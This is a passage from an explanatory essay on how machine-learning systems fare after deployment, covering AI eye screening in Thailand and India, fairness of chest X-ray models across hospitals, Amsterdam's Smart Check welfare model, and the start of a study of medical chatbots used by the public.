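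The study also does not show that the changes helped. The clinics referred 2,412 patients (31.5%), but this total includes both people with eye disease or poor eyesight and people whose photographs could not be graded. Slow connections and problems with cameras and their operators persisted. The study had no comparison group of clinics without the software. Because a specialist checked every photograph, it also could not test whether the system was safe to use alone or how much specialist time it would save.

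### Six hundred thousand patients in India

The largest body of evidence comes from Tamil Nadu, in southern India, where Aravind Eye Hospitals has used Google's system to screen more than 600,000 people. Brant and colleagues, several of whom work for Google or Aravind, checked a random sample of 4,537 photographs, one per patient, taken at 45 sites between January 2019 and July 2023. Three American eye doctors graded each photograph.

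On gradable photographs, the system's sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. It graded four of the severe cases as moderate, but that was enough for a referral, so every patient in the sample with confirmed severe disease would have seen a specialist. There were only 146 such patients, so the true miss rate could still be about 2%. The sample also left out photographs on which the three doctors could not agree, and these were probably among the hardest to grade.

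The system rejected 947 photographs (20.9%) as ungradable, about the same share as in Thailand. That is more than the 674 in which it found moderate or worse retinopathy. The eye doctors considered only 596 (13.1%) ungradable.

The system rejected 32.5% of photographs of people over 60, compared with 14.9% of those of younger people. Comparing accuracy only on gradable photographs would miss this gap. Brant and colleagues suggest that it arises because older people more often have cloudy eyes and pupils that do not open fully. Even if the cause is medical, older patients whose photographs are rejected still have to make extra trips.

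Aravind's routine gives patients more chances to get a gradable photograph than the original Thai routine did. Staff take up to three photographs of each eye, and if none is gradable, they use drops to widen the pupil and try again. Some of the 947 refusals may have been early attempts that a later photograph replaced, so the share of patients who left without a result could be below 20.9%. If an eye remains ungradable, staff refer the patient. At Aravind's small local "vision centres", an eye doctor also reviews each case remotely, so a patient can still get a doctor's opinion that day after a refusal.

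These results come from one well-tested system. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) compared several products for use in Indian public clinics and found sensitivities from 59.7% to 97.7% and specificities from 14.3% to 96.0%. The product that did best on most measures had a sensitivity of 68.3%, so it missed nearly a third of the people who needed a referral. A clinic that bought one of these products could have a serious accuracy problem even with dark rooms and fast internet.

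### How much a better model could fix

Google's system graded clear photographs well in both countries, so the failure in the Thai clinics was not due to its accuracy on gradable images. The software may still have contributed, because the quality check was part of the product and its developers chose how strict to make it. Brant and colleagues write that they set it to protect the accuracy of the grades and that each institution could in principle have its own setting.

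The Indian figures give a rough idea of how much a better general model could achieve. If it could read every photograph that the eye doctors could, the share refused would fall from 20.9% to 13.1%, a reduction of more than a third. In the invented clinic, a similar improvement would spare about 70 of the 189 healthy people an unnecessary trip. The rest would need a better photograph or a different referral rule to avoid the trip.

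One way to build such a model is to train it on the kind of photographs that ordinary clinics produce, since more varied data can help here, as with the smile detector. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* now advises developers to make sure their training data reflect real variation in image quality. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* (2023) describes a model whose developers did this from the start. Field workers without technical training photographed 9,778 people at 20 sites across India, using handheld cameras and no eye drops. The model reached a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 96.0%, although its developers tested it on photographs from the same collection.

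Specialist review of refused photographs, repeated attempts and eye drops are all sensible changes to the routine, but the evidence for them is weaker than it looks because none of these studies compared clinics that used them with clinics that did not. Aravind began working with Google in 2018, so its routine may have developed independently of the Thai findings. To measure the benefit, a health service could introduce the changes at some clinics before others and count how many patients leave with a result and how many travel unnecessarily.

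Some researchers have begun to measure what patients do after screening. *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026), from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, reports that people who received AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely as a comparison group to attend a specialist follow-up appointment. This could save the sight of people who would otherwise have stayed at home if the referrals are right, but if many referrals result from bad photographs, healthy people will also take up more of the specialists' appointments.

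## Chest X-ray models moved from one hospital to another

Google's eye-screening software graded clear photographs accurately in both Thailand and India, but other models have done worse when the patients or equipment changed. Chest X-rays are convenient for studying this problem because hospitals in several countries have published large collections of them, usually with each patient's diagnosis, age and sex. Researchers can train a model on one hospital's X-rays and test it on another's.

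### Models that tie on the standard test

Training usually starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers produce slightly different models. Suppose a developer trains two eye-screening models on photographs from one type of camera. One relies on small bleeds in the retina, and the other on a colour pattern that happens to accompany disease in that camera's pictures. Both score the same on held-out photographs from the same camera, but the second may fail with a new camera. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the standard test. These models may rely on different patterns and so behave differently in use.

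The team trained ten versions of a model for diabetic retinopathy that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of fine-tuning. They tested the versions on 3,712 photographs like those in the training data and on 287 from a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between versions on the new camera, and the smaller sample was unlikely to explain this (p = 0.007). Two of the versions gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed on the new one. A clinic that referred everyone above a fixed score could therefore refer different patients depending on which version it received.

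The same paper shows the size of the effect more clearly with everyday pictures. Fifty versions of a standard model had an average accuracy of 75.9% on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A larger model, pretrained on far more pictures, did much better on the pixelated copies, getting 55.5% right, but its versions also differed more on damaged pictures than on clean ones.

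Underspecification is different from a flaw in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer model that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors sometimes draw around suspicious moles. Any model trained on such photographs would score better by using the ink, so the developer has to change the data. An underspecified procedure may already have produced a good model, but the developer has to test under the new conditions to identify it.

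### Fairness at home and elsewhere

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that is fair at one hospital stays fair at others. They trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston. Each model predicted one of four labels: fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), an enlarged heart, or "no finding", meaning the X-ray looks normal. They then tested the models on five other collections of X-rays.

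| Collection | Place | Images | "No finding" | Collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 39.8% | 3.4% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 10.0% | 8.7% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 53.8% | 4.7% |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | not labelled | 28.4% |
| PadChest | Alicante | 144,478 | 34.9% | 0.3% |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | 41.2% | 0.7% |

Differences between patients can't explain all of this variation. Two of the collections come from Bethesda, but collapsed lungs are six times as common in one as in the other, probably because the people who assembled them selected images differently. Moving a model between data sets therefore only approximates moving it between hospitals.

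Yang and colleagues compared patients aged 18 to 40 with those over 80, Black patients with white patients, women with men, and Black women with white men. Only the Boston and Stanford collections recorded race. They measured how much the rate of missed disease differed between groups, because missing a disease can delay treatment. For the "no finding" label, they compared how often a model called ill patients healthy. Gaps between the age groups reached 30 percentage points.

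One possible cause is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the diagnosis in the training data but has no medical connection to it. For example, a model might use signs of a patient's age instead of signs of disease. To measure how much information about age, sex and race the models contained, Yang and colleagues froze the part of each model that turns an X-ray into a list of numbers, then trained a simple classifier to guess the patient's group from those numbers. Models whose numbers made the group easier to guess tended to have larger gaps. The correlation, where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lungs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can contain this information without using it for the diagnosis.

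They then tried several ways to correct the models during training. Some gave more weight to patients from small groups. Others added an adversary, a second program that predicts the patient's group from the model's numbers, and penalised the model whenever the adversary was right. On Boston patients, ordinary models had a gap of about 20 percentage points between the two age groups in how often they missed an enlarged heart. Some corrected models closed this gap with similar overall accuracy. However, the fairer models tended to have larger differences between groups in how well their probabilities matched the true risk.

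The most accurate models in Boston were usually also the most accurate at the other hospitals, but the fairest models in Boston were often not the fairest elsewhere. The team examined 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient group. In eight, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston clearly tended to have smaller gaps elsewhere too. The relationship was weak in three and reversed in the other five, where choosing the fairest model in Boston would have tended to give a less fair one elsewhere.

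A gap can appear at a new hospital even if there was none before, because a move can harm one group more than another:

gap at the new hospital = gap at home + change in women's error rate − change in men's error rate

For example, one model trained at Stanford misclassified ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate there. When the team tested it in Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points (figures are rounded).

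Developers often have to choose a model before they have data from the hospital that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing a model using only the Boston data, across 42 combinations of new data set, diagnosis and patient group. The method that worked best on the new data sets was to discard the inaccurate models and then choose the one whose internal representations contained the least information about the patient's group. This worked better than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, one that used an adversary had the smallest gaps on the new data sets on average.

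The team compared each method with an imaginary developer who could see the new hospital's data and choose the fairest model for it. By definition, no method could do better than that developer, so this rule is for developers who cannot test locally and does not justify skipping a local test when one is possible.

### Three changes at once

An earlier paper, *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022), helps explain why corrections made at one hospital so often fail at another. It uses causal diagrams, in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. A simple diagram for X-rays has boxes for hospital, patients, disease and image. One arrow runs from patients to disease, because older people are more likely to have an enlarged heart. Arrows also run from patients and from disease to the image,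 because age and illness both change how a chest looks.

The hospital can have an arrow to each of the other three boxes, and each arrow represents a different kind of distribution shift. An arrow to patients represents a demographic shift, such as an older population. An arrow to disease represents a label shift, where similar patients are ill more often or doctors label them differently. An arrow to the image represents a covariate shift, such as one caused by a different X-ray machine.

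If only the mix of patients changes, people of the same age with the same disease still produce the same kinds of images. The model then misses disease in each age group as often as before, so a correction that made those rates equal still works. The same is true if only the disease rates change, as in the earlier example of one test used in a hospital and a village. But a new X-ray machine might obscure early signs of disease more in older patients than in younger ones, and the original correction would not account for that.

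Schrouff and colleagues found all three arrows in a real case. They trained a model to recognise skin conditions using patients from 17 American sites and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia, counting an answer as right if the correct condition was among the model's top three guesses. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points in the United States and 12.86 in Colombia. The Colombian patients were older, and some conditions were more or less common even among people of the same age and sex. The images differed too. For one common diagnosis in older women, a typical case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States.

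In a second case, the correction did harm. The team trained a model on patients in a Boston hospital's general intensive care units to predict who would stay longer than three days, then tested it in the same hospital's cardiac units. In both, accuracy differed by about 7 points between the best- and worst-served age groups. A correction narrowed the gap to 0.8 points in the general units but widened it to 11.4 in the cardiac units. The original model had been less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units but more accurate for them in the cardiac units, so the correction probably helped a group that already had an advantage there.

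Most methods for keeping a model fair after a move assume that only one arrow is present. Schrouff and colleagues suggest collecting data early from the places where a model will be used, so that developers can test which arrows exist. These tests can detect a change but cannot show that nothing has changed, especially with few patients. They also depend on a diagram that the researchers may have drawn wrongly.

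### Large pretrained models

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large model pretrained on many images and adaptable to particular tasks. Gaps between groups of patients can remain, even though pretraining on more varied X-rays might be expected to reduce them. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a leading chest X-ray model missed disease more often in women, Black patients and younger patients, across five collections of X-rays from different countries. The model's gaps were larger than those of the radiologists it was compared with.

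Several studies from 2026 test whether removing information about patients' groups makes chest X-ray models fairer. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) erased the information about age, sex and race that a simple classifier could detect in the output of two foundation models. They then trained small diagnostic models on the altered output, using the Stanford collection. Before erasure, the model built on BiomedCLIP wrongly classified ill patients under 40 as healthy 16.7 percentage points more often than ill patients in the largest age group. Erasure reduced this gap to 5.4 points. With RAD-DINO, a model made for X-rays, the gap fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points. Erasure was incomplete, since a more complex classifier could still identify sex almost perfectly from RAD-DINO's output.

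These results are broadly consistent with Yang and colleagues' rule. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026), by Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, describes an exception. They adapted RAD-DINO using information from different layers of its network. The version that used only early layers revealed the least about race but had the largest differences in accuracy between groups. They concluded that developers have to measure fairness directly for each diagnosis.

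Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, prove that removing all information about a group can itself cause errors. Suppose 30% of older patients and 10% of younger patients have an enlarged heart. If a model's output contains no trace of age, it must flag the same share of both groups, say 20%. Even if it makes as few mistakes as possible, it will miss 10 of every 100 older patients and wrongly flag 10 of every 100 younger ones. In general, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their disease rates:

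error rate in group 1 + error rate in group 2 ≥ |disease rate in group 1 − disease rate in group 2|

They recommend a narrower target. Among patients with the disease, it should not be possible to tell a patient's group from the model's numbers, and the same should hold among patients without it. If only disease rates then change, error rates stay equal between the groups. The team tested this on Stanford X-rays, removing half of the women with fluid in their lungs so that men and women had different disease rates. An ordinary model's error rates differed by 10 points between the sexes. Removing information about sex in general reduced the gap to 5 points, and the narrower method reduced it to 2. However, both methods widened the difference between the sexes in how reliable a positive result was, which was also the issue in the COMPAS dispute.

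In theory, the general method should have made the error rates less equal, but it made them more equal. Parikh and colleagues think such methods often help because they fail to remove all the information and only discourage the model from relying on it too heavily. This could also explain why an adversary did well in Yang and colleagues' tests. None of these three 2026 studies tested a corrected model at a different hospital, so they neither confirm nor overturn Yang and colleagues' finding about which models do best when moved.

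### Testing and retuning at the new hospital

In 2024, the American regulator of medical devices did not require developers to test a model on data from outside hospitals, according to Yang and colleagues. Some developers do so anyway. In *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation*, Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial chest X-ray model trained at Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok on most of a collection of 874,858 images. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes it. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random patient with a condition higher than a random patient without it. The average AUC was 0.994 at Siriraj and 0.970 on 5,992 X-rays from 13 other Thai hospitals.

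This is a good result for a single model used in many places, and most hospitals could not collect so many X-rays themselves. Still, the chance of ranking a pair of patients wrongly rose fivefold, from 0.6% to 3%. The Siriraj test was also relatively easy, because the team excluded blurred images and images from portable machines. The averages don't show whether the gaps between groups of patients changed.

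If a model does badly at a new hospital, its developers can fine-tune it on local images. *GreenRFM* (2026) reports a test of this with abdominal scans, in which a model trained elsewhere had an AUC of 0.705 at the new site. Adjusting the model to the appearance of local images helped a little, and adjusting it to local disease rates and to the way local doctors described findings helped more. Full fine-tuning on the site's data raised its AUC to 0.821, compared with 0.804 for a model trained only on local data.

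Too little local data can make a model worse. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) reports an attempt to adapt a model to a cheap handheld ultrasound probe. Fine-tuning on two images significantly increased the model's errors. Results improved steadily with four or more images, but no version was significantly better than the original. The local labels, which were outlines traced on the images, were part of the problem. They differed from the hospital's own measurements by about 10 millimetres, so even a model that copied them perfectly would have seemed inaccurate against the hospital's records.

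A hospital therefore needs to compare the retuned model with the original on images not used for retuning. In *MedAdaptAgent*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a program that adapts medical imaging models to new sites. When the program chose whichever version scored highest on the few available labels, it sometimes replaced the original with a worse model. When it also required evidence of an improvement over the original, these harmful replacements fell by 30.8% in classification tasks.

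Higher accuracy after retuning doesn't guarantee smaller gaps between groups of patients. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) cites a comparison of ways to adapt one foundation model to detect pneumonia. Training a simple classifier on the model's output made the results more biased than using the model unadapted, while two other methods made them less biased. A hospital would have to check each group separately, which is hard for rare conditions. At the rate in the Alicante collection, 1,000 X-rays would include only about three cases of collapsed lung.

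### What X-ray files leave out

These experiments vary the data but not the staff, the workflow or the purpose of the tool, so they would not detect a difference like the one between the two villages with identical data but unequal access to a specialist. Yang and colleagues focused on missed disease because they assumed hospitals would use the models for screening. Missed disease might matter much less in a hospital where radiologists read every image the same day.

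Yang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each data set. A hospital would have to choose a threshold itself, and it could do so in the same way only if it had labelled X-rays of its own. The gaps might have been different if the researchers had kept the threshold from Boston.

Chamveha and colleagues came closer to studying use by asking five chest radiologists to compare the Thai system's findings with their own. They reported 93.6% agreement on diagnoses, but they counted a case as agreement even if the radiologist had to add a finding the system had missed, as long as the system had flagged something else. The test also could not measure how patients would fare if busy doctors relied on the system.

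*AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, a trial protocol, describes a study that begins with local validation on 1,092 X-rays. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the AUC was 0.81, but at the chosen threshold the software missed 45% of cases. The researchers then plan to run a stepped-wedge trial, in which groups start using the tool at different times so that researchers can compare results with and without it. They will keep the models unchanged throughout so that the effects of retuning can't be mistaken for the effects of how doctors use the tool.

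## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare fraud model

The X-ray models were often less fair at a new hospital. In Amsterdam, a fairness correction failed even though the model stayed in the same city. The welfare department had built a model, Smart Check, to choose which benefit applications to investigate. During development, the department removed most of a gap between nationalities, but new gaps appeared when the city used the model on live applications in 2023.

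Outsiders know a lot about Smart Check because the city let Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examine it with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the history, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the statistics. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so Lighthouse designed the tests, and the city ran them and sent back totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, so small differences between the figures may mean little.

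### Fewer and better investigations

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every application for welfare and can send doubtful ones to investigators. The investigators may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. The applicant may wait longer for money during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who used to be a fraud investigator, told the journalists that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

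The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and treat vulnerable groups fairly. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

Officials knew the harm such a system could do. Partly because of an algorithm, the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, of child care benefit fraud, and it had resigned over this in 2021. Smart Check therefore had several human checks. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, which the city wrote for a public list of government software, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it and a third would make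 the decision.

### Learning from past suspicion

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had opened these investigations because something looked suspicious, so the data contained no outcomes for people nobody had suspected. The labels also depended on staff judgement, and the city admitted that they were open to interpretation. If staff had wrongly found fault with one ethnic group more often, the model could learn that its members were a higher risk, which is the same measurement bias as in the hiring model.

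The model used 15 inputs, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. But any input can differ somewhat between groups, so leaving out nationality does not guarantee equal results.

The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", which calculates points for each input separately and adds them up:

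total = points for previous benefits + points for assets + points for addresses + …

Staff could therefore see how much each input had contributed to the result. In the Dutch legal article *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) note that the statistics behind each input's points are still hard to follow. An applicant might learn that her addresses had raised her score without getting a reason she could dispute.

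The software turned the total into a score between 0 and 1 and flagged applications above 0.56.

### Four measures of one model

The city then had to decide what a fair result would be. Lighthouse calculated four measures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
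| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants wrongly flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. As in the COMPAS dispute, each side could choose a measure that supported its position.

The city chose the false positive share because a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that a measure of efficiency. The city based its choice on what happens to applicants, as advocates of designing for the setting recommend.

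However, the chosen measure can hide unequal treatment of blameless applicants. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data deserved investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, the city would have recorded perfect fairness, but a blameless non-Dutch applicant would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a blameless Dutch applicant. This gap would be much smaller among ordinary applicants, because nearly all of them are blameless in every group.

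### The first version and its correction

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality 30% more often than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

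The team also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which organisations rarely do before they introduce such a system. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the team used reweighting, which makes some training examples count for more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 people with Western nationalities, 40 of whom deserved investigation, and 100 with non-Western nationalities, 60 of whom did. A common formula gives each person this weight:

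weight = number expected if nationality and outcome were unrelated / actual number

If nationality and deserving investigation were unrelated, 50 people in each group would have deserved investigation. Each of the 40 Western cases therefore gets a weight of 50/40, or 1.25, and each of the 60 non-Western cases gets 50/60, or 0.83. Among people who did not deserve investigation, the weights are reversed. After weighting, the two groups look equally risky, so inputs that indirectly reveal nationality help the model less. Amsterdam changed its weights in the same directions.

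Reweighting removes the difference between groups whether it came from prejudiced staff or from real differences in the applications. It also relies on counts from one set of past cases, and another set might need different weights.

In development, reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, which was the measure the city had chosen. But men remained at a disadvantage, and the gap in the false discovery rate grew, probably because the model now flagged weaker cases among Western applicants and only stronger ones among non-Western applicants. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting widened that gap. After the story appeared, a spokesperson confirmed that the city's bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

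Developers usually can't close every gap at once, as the COMPAS dispute showed, but a more accurate model can sometimes narrow several. Lighthouse Reports overstates the difficulty when it compares the task to a game of whack-a-mole in which narrowing one gap always widens another.

### The pilot

Internal tests suggested that the corrected model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city went ahead with a live pilot. Lighthouse reports that the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the city says it started in April. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation.

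| | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First version | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| After reweighting, in development | Little difference | Men |
| Live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also failed at its main purpose. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were about as likely to be right as theirs.

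Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low. More than half of the people in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7%. To see why this matters, suppose that half of the training cases and 7% of real applicants deserve investigation, and that the two populations are otherwise alike. The odds that a score represents then have to be adjusted:

odds in use = odds in training × (0.07 / 0.93) / (0.50 / 0.50)

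A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1 in the training data, but only about 0.1 to 1 in use, which is a probability of 9%. To flag only people whose odds of deserving it were at least 1.27 to 1 in use, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. The same problem arises when one test is used in both a hospital and a village. The city could easily have raised the threshold, but this would also have changed the gaps between groups, and the published totals don't show in which direction.

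The city gives a more favourable account on its research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account is better supported on performance because it uses totals from the pilot, while the city gives no figures. Lighthouse also notes that the model had replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker results from the same months for comparison.

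"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the pilot's results on bias. If the model wrongly flagged 100 people in a pilot with equal numbers of men and women, a 22% gap would mean 55 women and 45 men, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. He and others wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. But in late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April.

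### The council that said no

Benefit recipients, the people most likely to face an investigation, had opposed the model two years earlier. In autumn 2021, city staff showed the plan to the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. "We distrusted it from the start," Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told the journalists. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project.

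It objected that using age and similar characteristics to predict fraud was discriminatory. It also said that processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that the city was using algorithms on its residents without democratic control. The city removed age and reduced the number of inputs, which partly answered the first objection, but it could not answer the other two by changing the model. Selbst and colleagues would call this the formalism trap, because the city treated an objection about rights as a request for better variables.

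De Koning doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the idea and thought there was "too much emotion" in the group. Openresearch.amsterdam presents the consultation as a success that helped the developers improve the model. Neither account mentions that the council could influence the design but could not stop the project, unlike Te Hiku's language specialists, who could block a release. Elected politicians had little more say than the council at first. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, learned of the project in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin.

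The Participation Council no longer exists, and its former members did not get what they wanted from the city's return to caseworkers either. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and said that her group had always complained about it. She and other advocates would have preferred the city to work on the rising cost of living and the constant demands for paperwork.

### A changed population or a mistaken task

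One explanation for the failure is that the correction suited the development data but stopped working on new applicants. The best evidence for this is the gap between men and women, which the city had not tried to correct. Men were still at a disadvantage after reweighting, but in the pilot women were at a disadvantage instead. Reweighting alone cannot explain that reversal, so something else must have changed between development and the pilot, unless the reversal was chance.

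A change in the applicants may not explain the reversal. A false positive is a flag that staff later judge unnecessary, so a change in how staff judged cases could also have moved the gaps between groups. The pilot's gaps ran in the same direction as the caseworkers' own. Perhaps women and Dutch nationals more often had harmless irregularities in their applications that both caseworkers and the model flagged. Lighthouse finds the reversal hard to explain. A longer trial could have shown whether it would last, and investigating a random sample of applicants would have provided labels that did not depend on earlier suspicion.

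The other explanation is that the city should not have used any model for this job. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, held this view before the pilot began. He thought it illegitimate to judge people by predictions based on other people's past behaviour, and argued that correcting for nationality could still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off. Such gaps would be very hard to find because the groups would be so small. If the city had divided its 1,600 applicants by sex, nationality, parenthood and three age bands, it would have had 24 groups of about 67 people, with perhaps five wrong flags in each.

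The pilot can't settle whether the task was legitimate. Even if it had shown no gaps, the Participation Council would still have objected over privacy and democratic control. The results do suggest, as critics argued, that the model wasn't useful enough to justify the intrusion, although the city never tested a higher threshold. Meuwese and colleagues add that the city explained why it chose an explainable model, but not why it needed machine learning or why it hadn't considered simpler rules. This is close to the solutionism trap. The project cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, and IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting that the city could have hired people to contact residents in person.

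De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Such a tool might also make more mistakes for some groups than for others, but a mistake would usually lead to an unnecessary letter rather than a visit from an investigator.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, defended it by pointing out that stopping it meant returning to caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than staff, and noted that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but, by the time of the 2025 story, had postponed it several times. These are good reasons to think the city owed applicants a better process, but they don't establish that Smart Check was one.

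### Profiling after Smart Check

Amsterdam has not tried again. In March 2025, Bodaar told the journalists that the city would no longer use AI to evaluate welfare applicants.

Dutch experts still disagree about whether other authorities should use such models. Meuwese and colleagues, who all belong to the non-profit Algorithm Audit, describe a 2023 opinion by a committee it convened on a similar model in Rotterdam. The committee accepted profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions and recommended using software, staff and random samples side by side. By contrast, *Principes voor profilering* (2026), a report by the Dutch state commission against discrimination and racism, urges the government to stop data-driven profiling altogether. It recommends checking people at random or checking everybody, and argues that there is often no evidence that profiling adds value.

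Those methods select people without regard to their group, but they trouble more people needlessly. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and caseworkers investigate 70 people and find all 30, troubling 40 needlessly. A random check of 70 would find about two frauds and trouble 68 people needlessly, and a check of everyone would trouble 970. Until 2007, Amsterdam visited every applicant at home. A universal check would be easier to defend if it were a brief look at documents. The example also favors the caseworkers by assuming they find every fraud. No one knows how many problems they miss among people they never investigate, and only random checks could show this.

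The commission also describes OxRec, a tool that the Dutch probation service used about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. In February 2026, government inspectors reported that OxRec contained software errors and relied on data from a different population than the one it was used to assess. The service had received warnings about possible discrimination in 2020 but took no concrete measures in the following years. Amsterdam, by contrast, stopped its model within months of the pilot because it had measured the gaps and agreed beforehand that bias would be a reason to stop.

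Few public bodies allow this kind of examination. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent audit of a public employment agency based on five years of real decisions, notes there is still little evidence on how such systems behave once organisations use them. With five years of data, an auditor can check whether a gap lasts, which Amsterdam could not do with a pilot of a few months.

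## Medical chatbots used by the public and by clinicians in Nairobi

Unlike Smart Check, which Amsterdam built for one job in one city, ChatGPT was not built for a particular clinic or kind of patient, but millions of people ask it about their symptoms. The large language models behind such chatbots do very well on medical licensing exams, so they are strong candidates for a general model that works anywhere. Two studies tested one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with members of the public in Britain and clinicians in Kenya.

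### Ten invented illnesses

Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), first released as a preprint in April 2025. Each participant read one or two of ten descriptions of an illness and imagined having it. They then chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the descriptions and agreed on the right action for each, and four other doctors had listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

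The team randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
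|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

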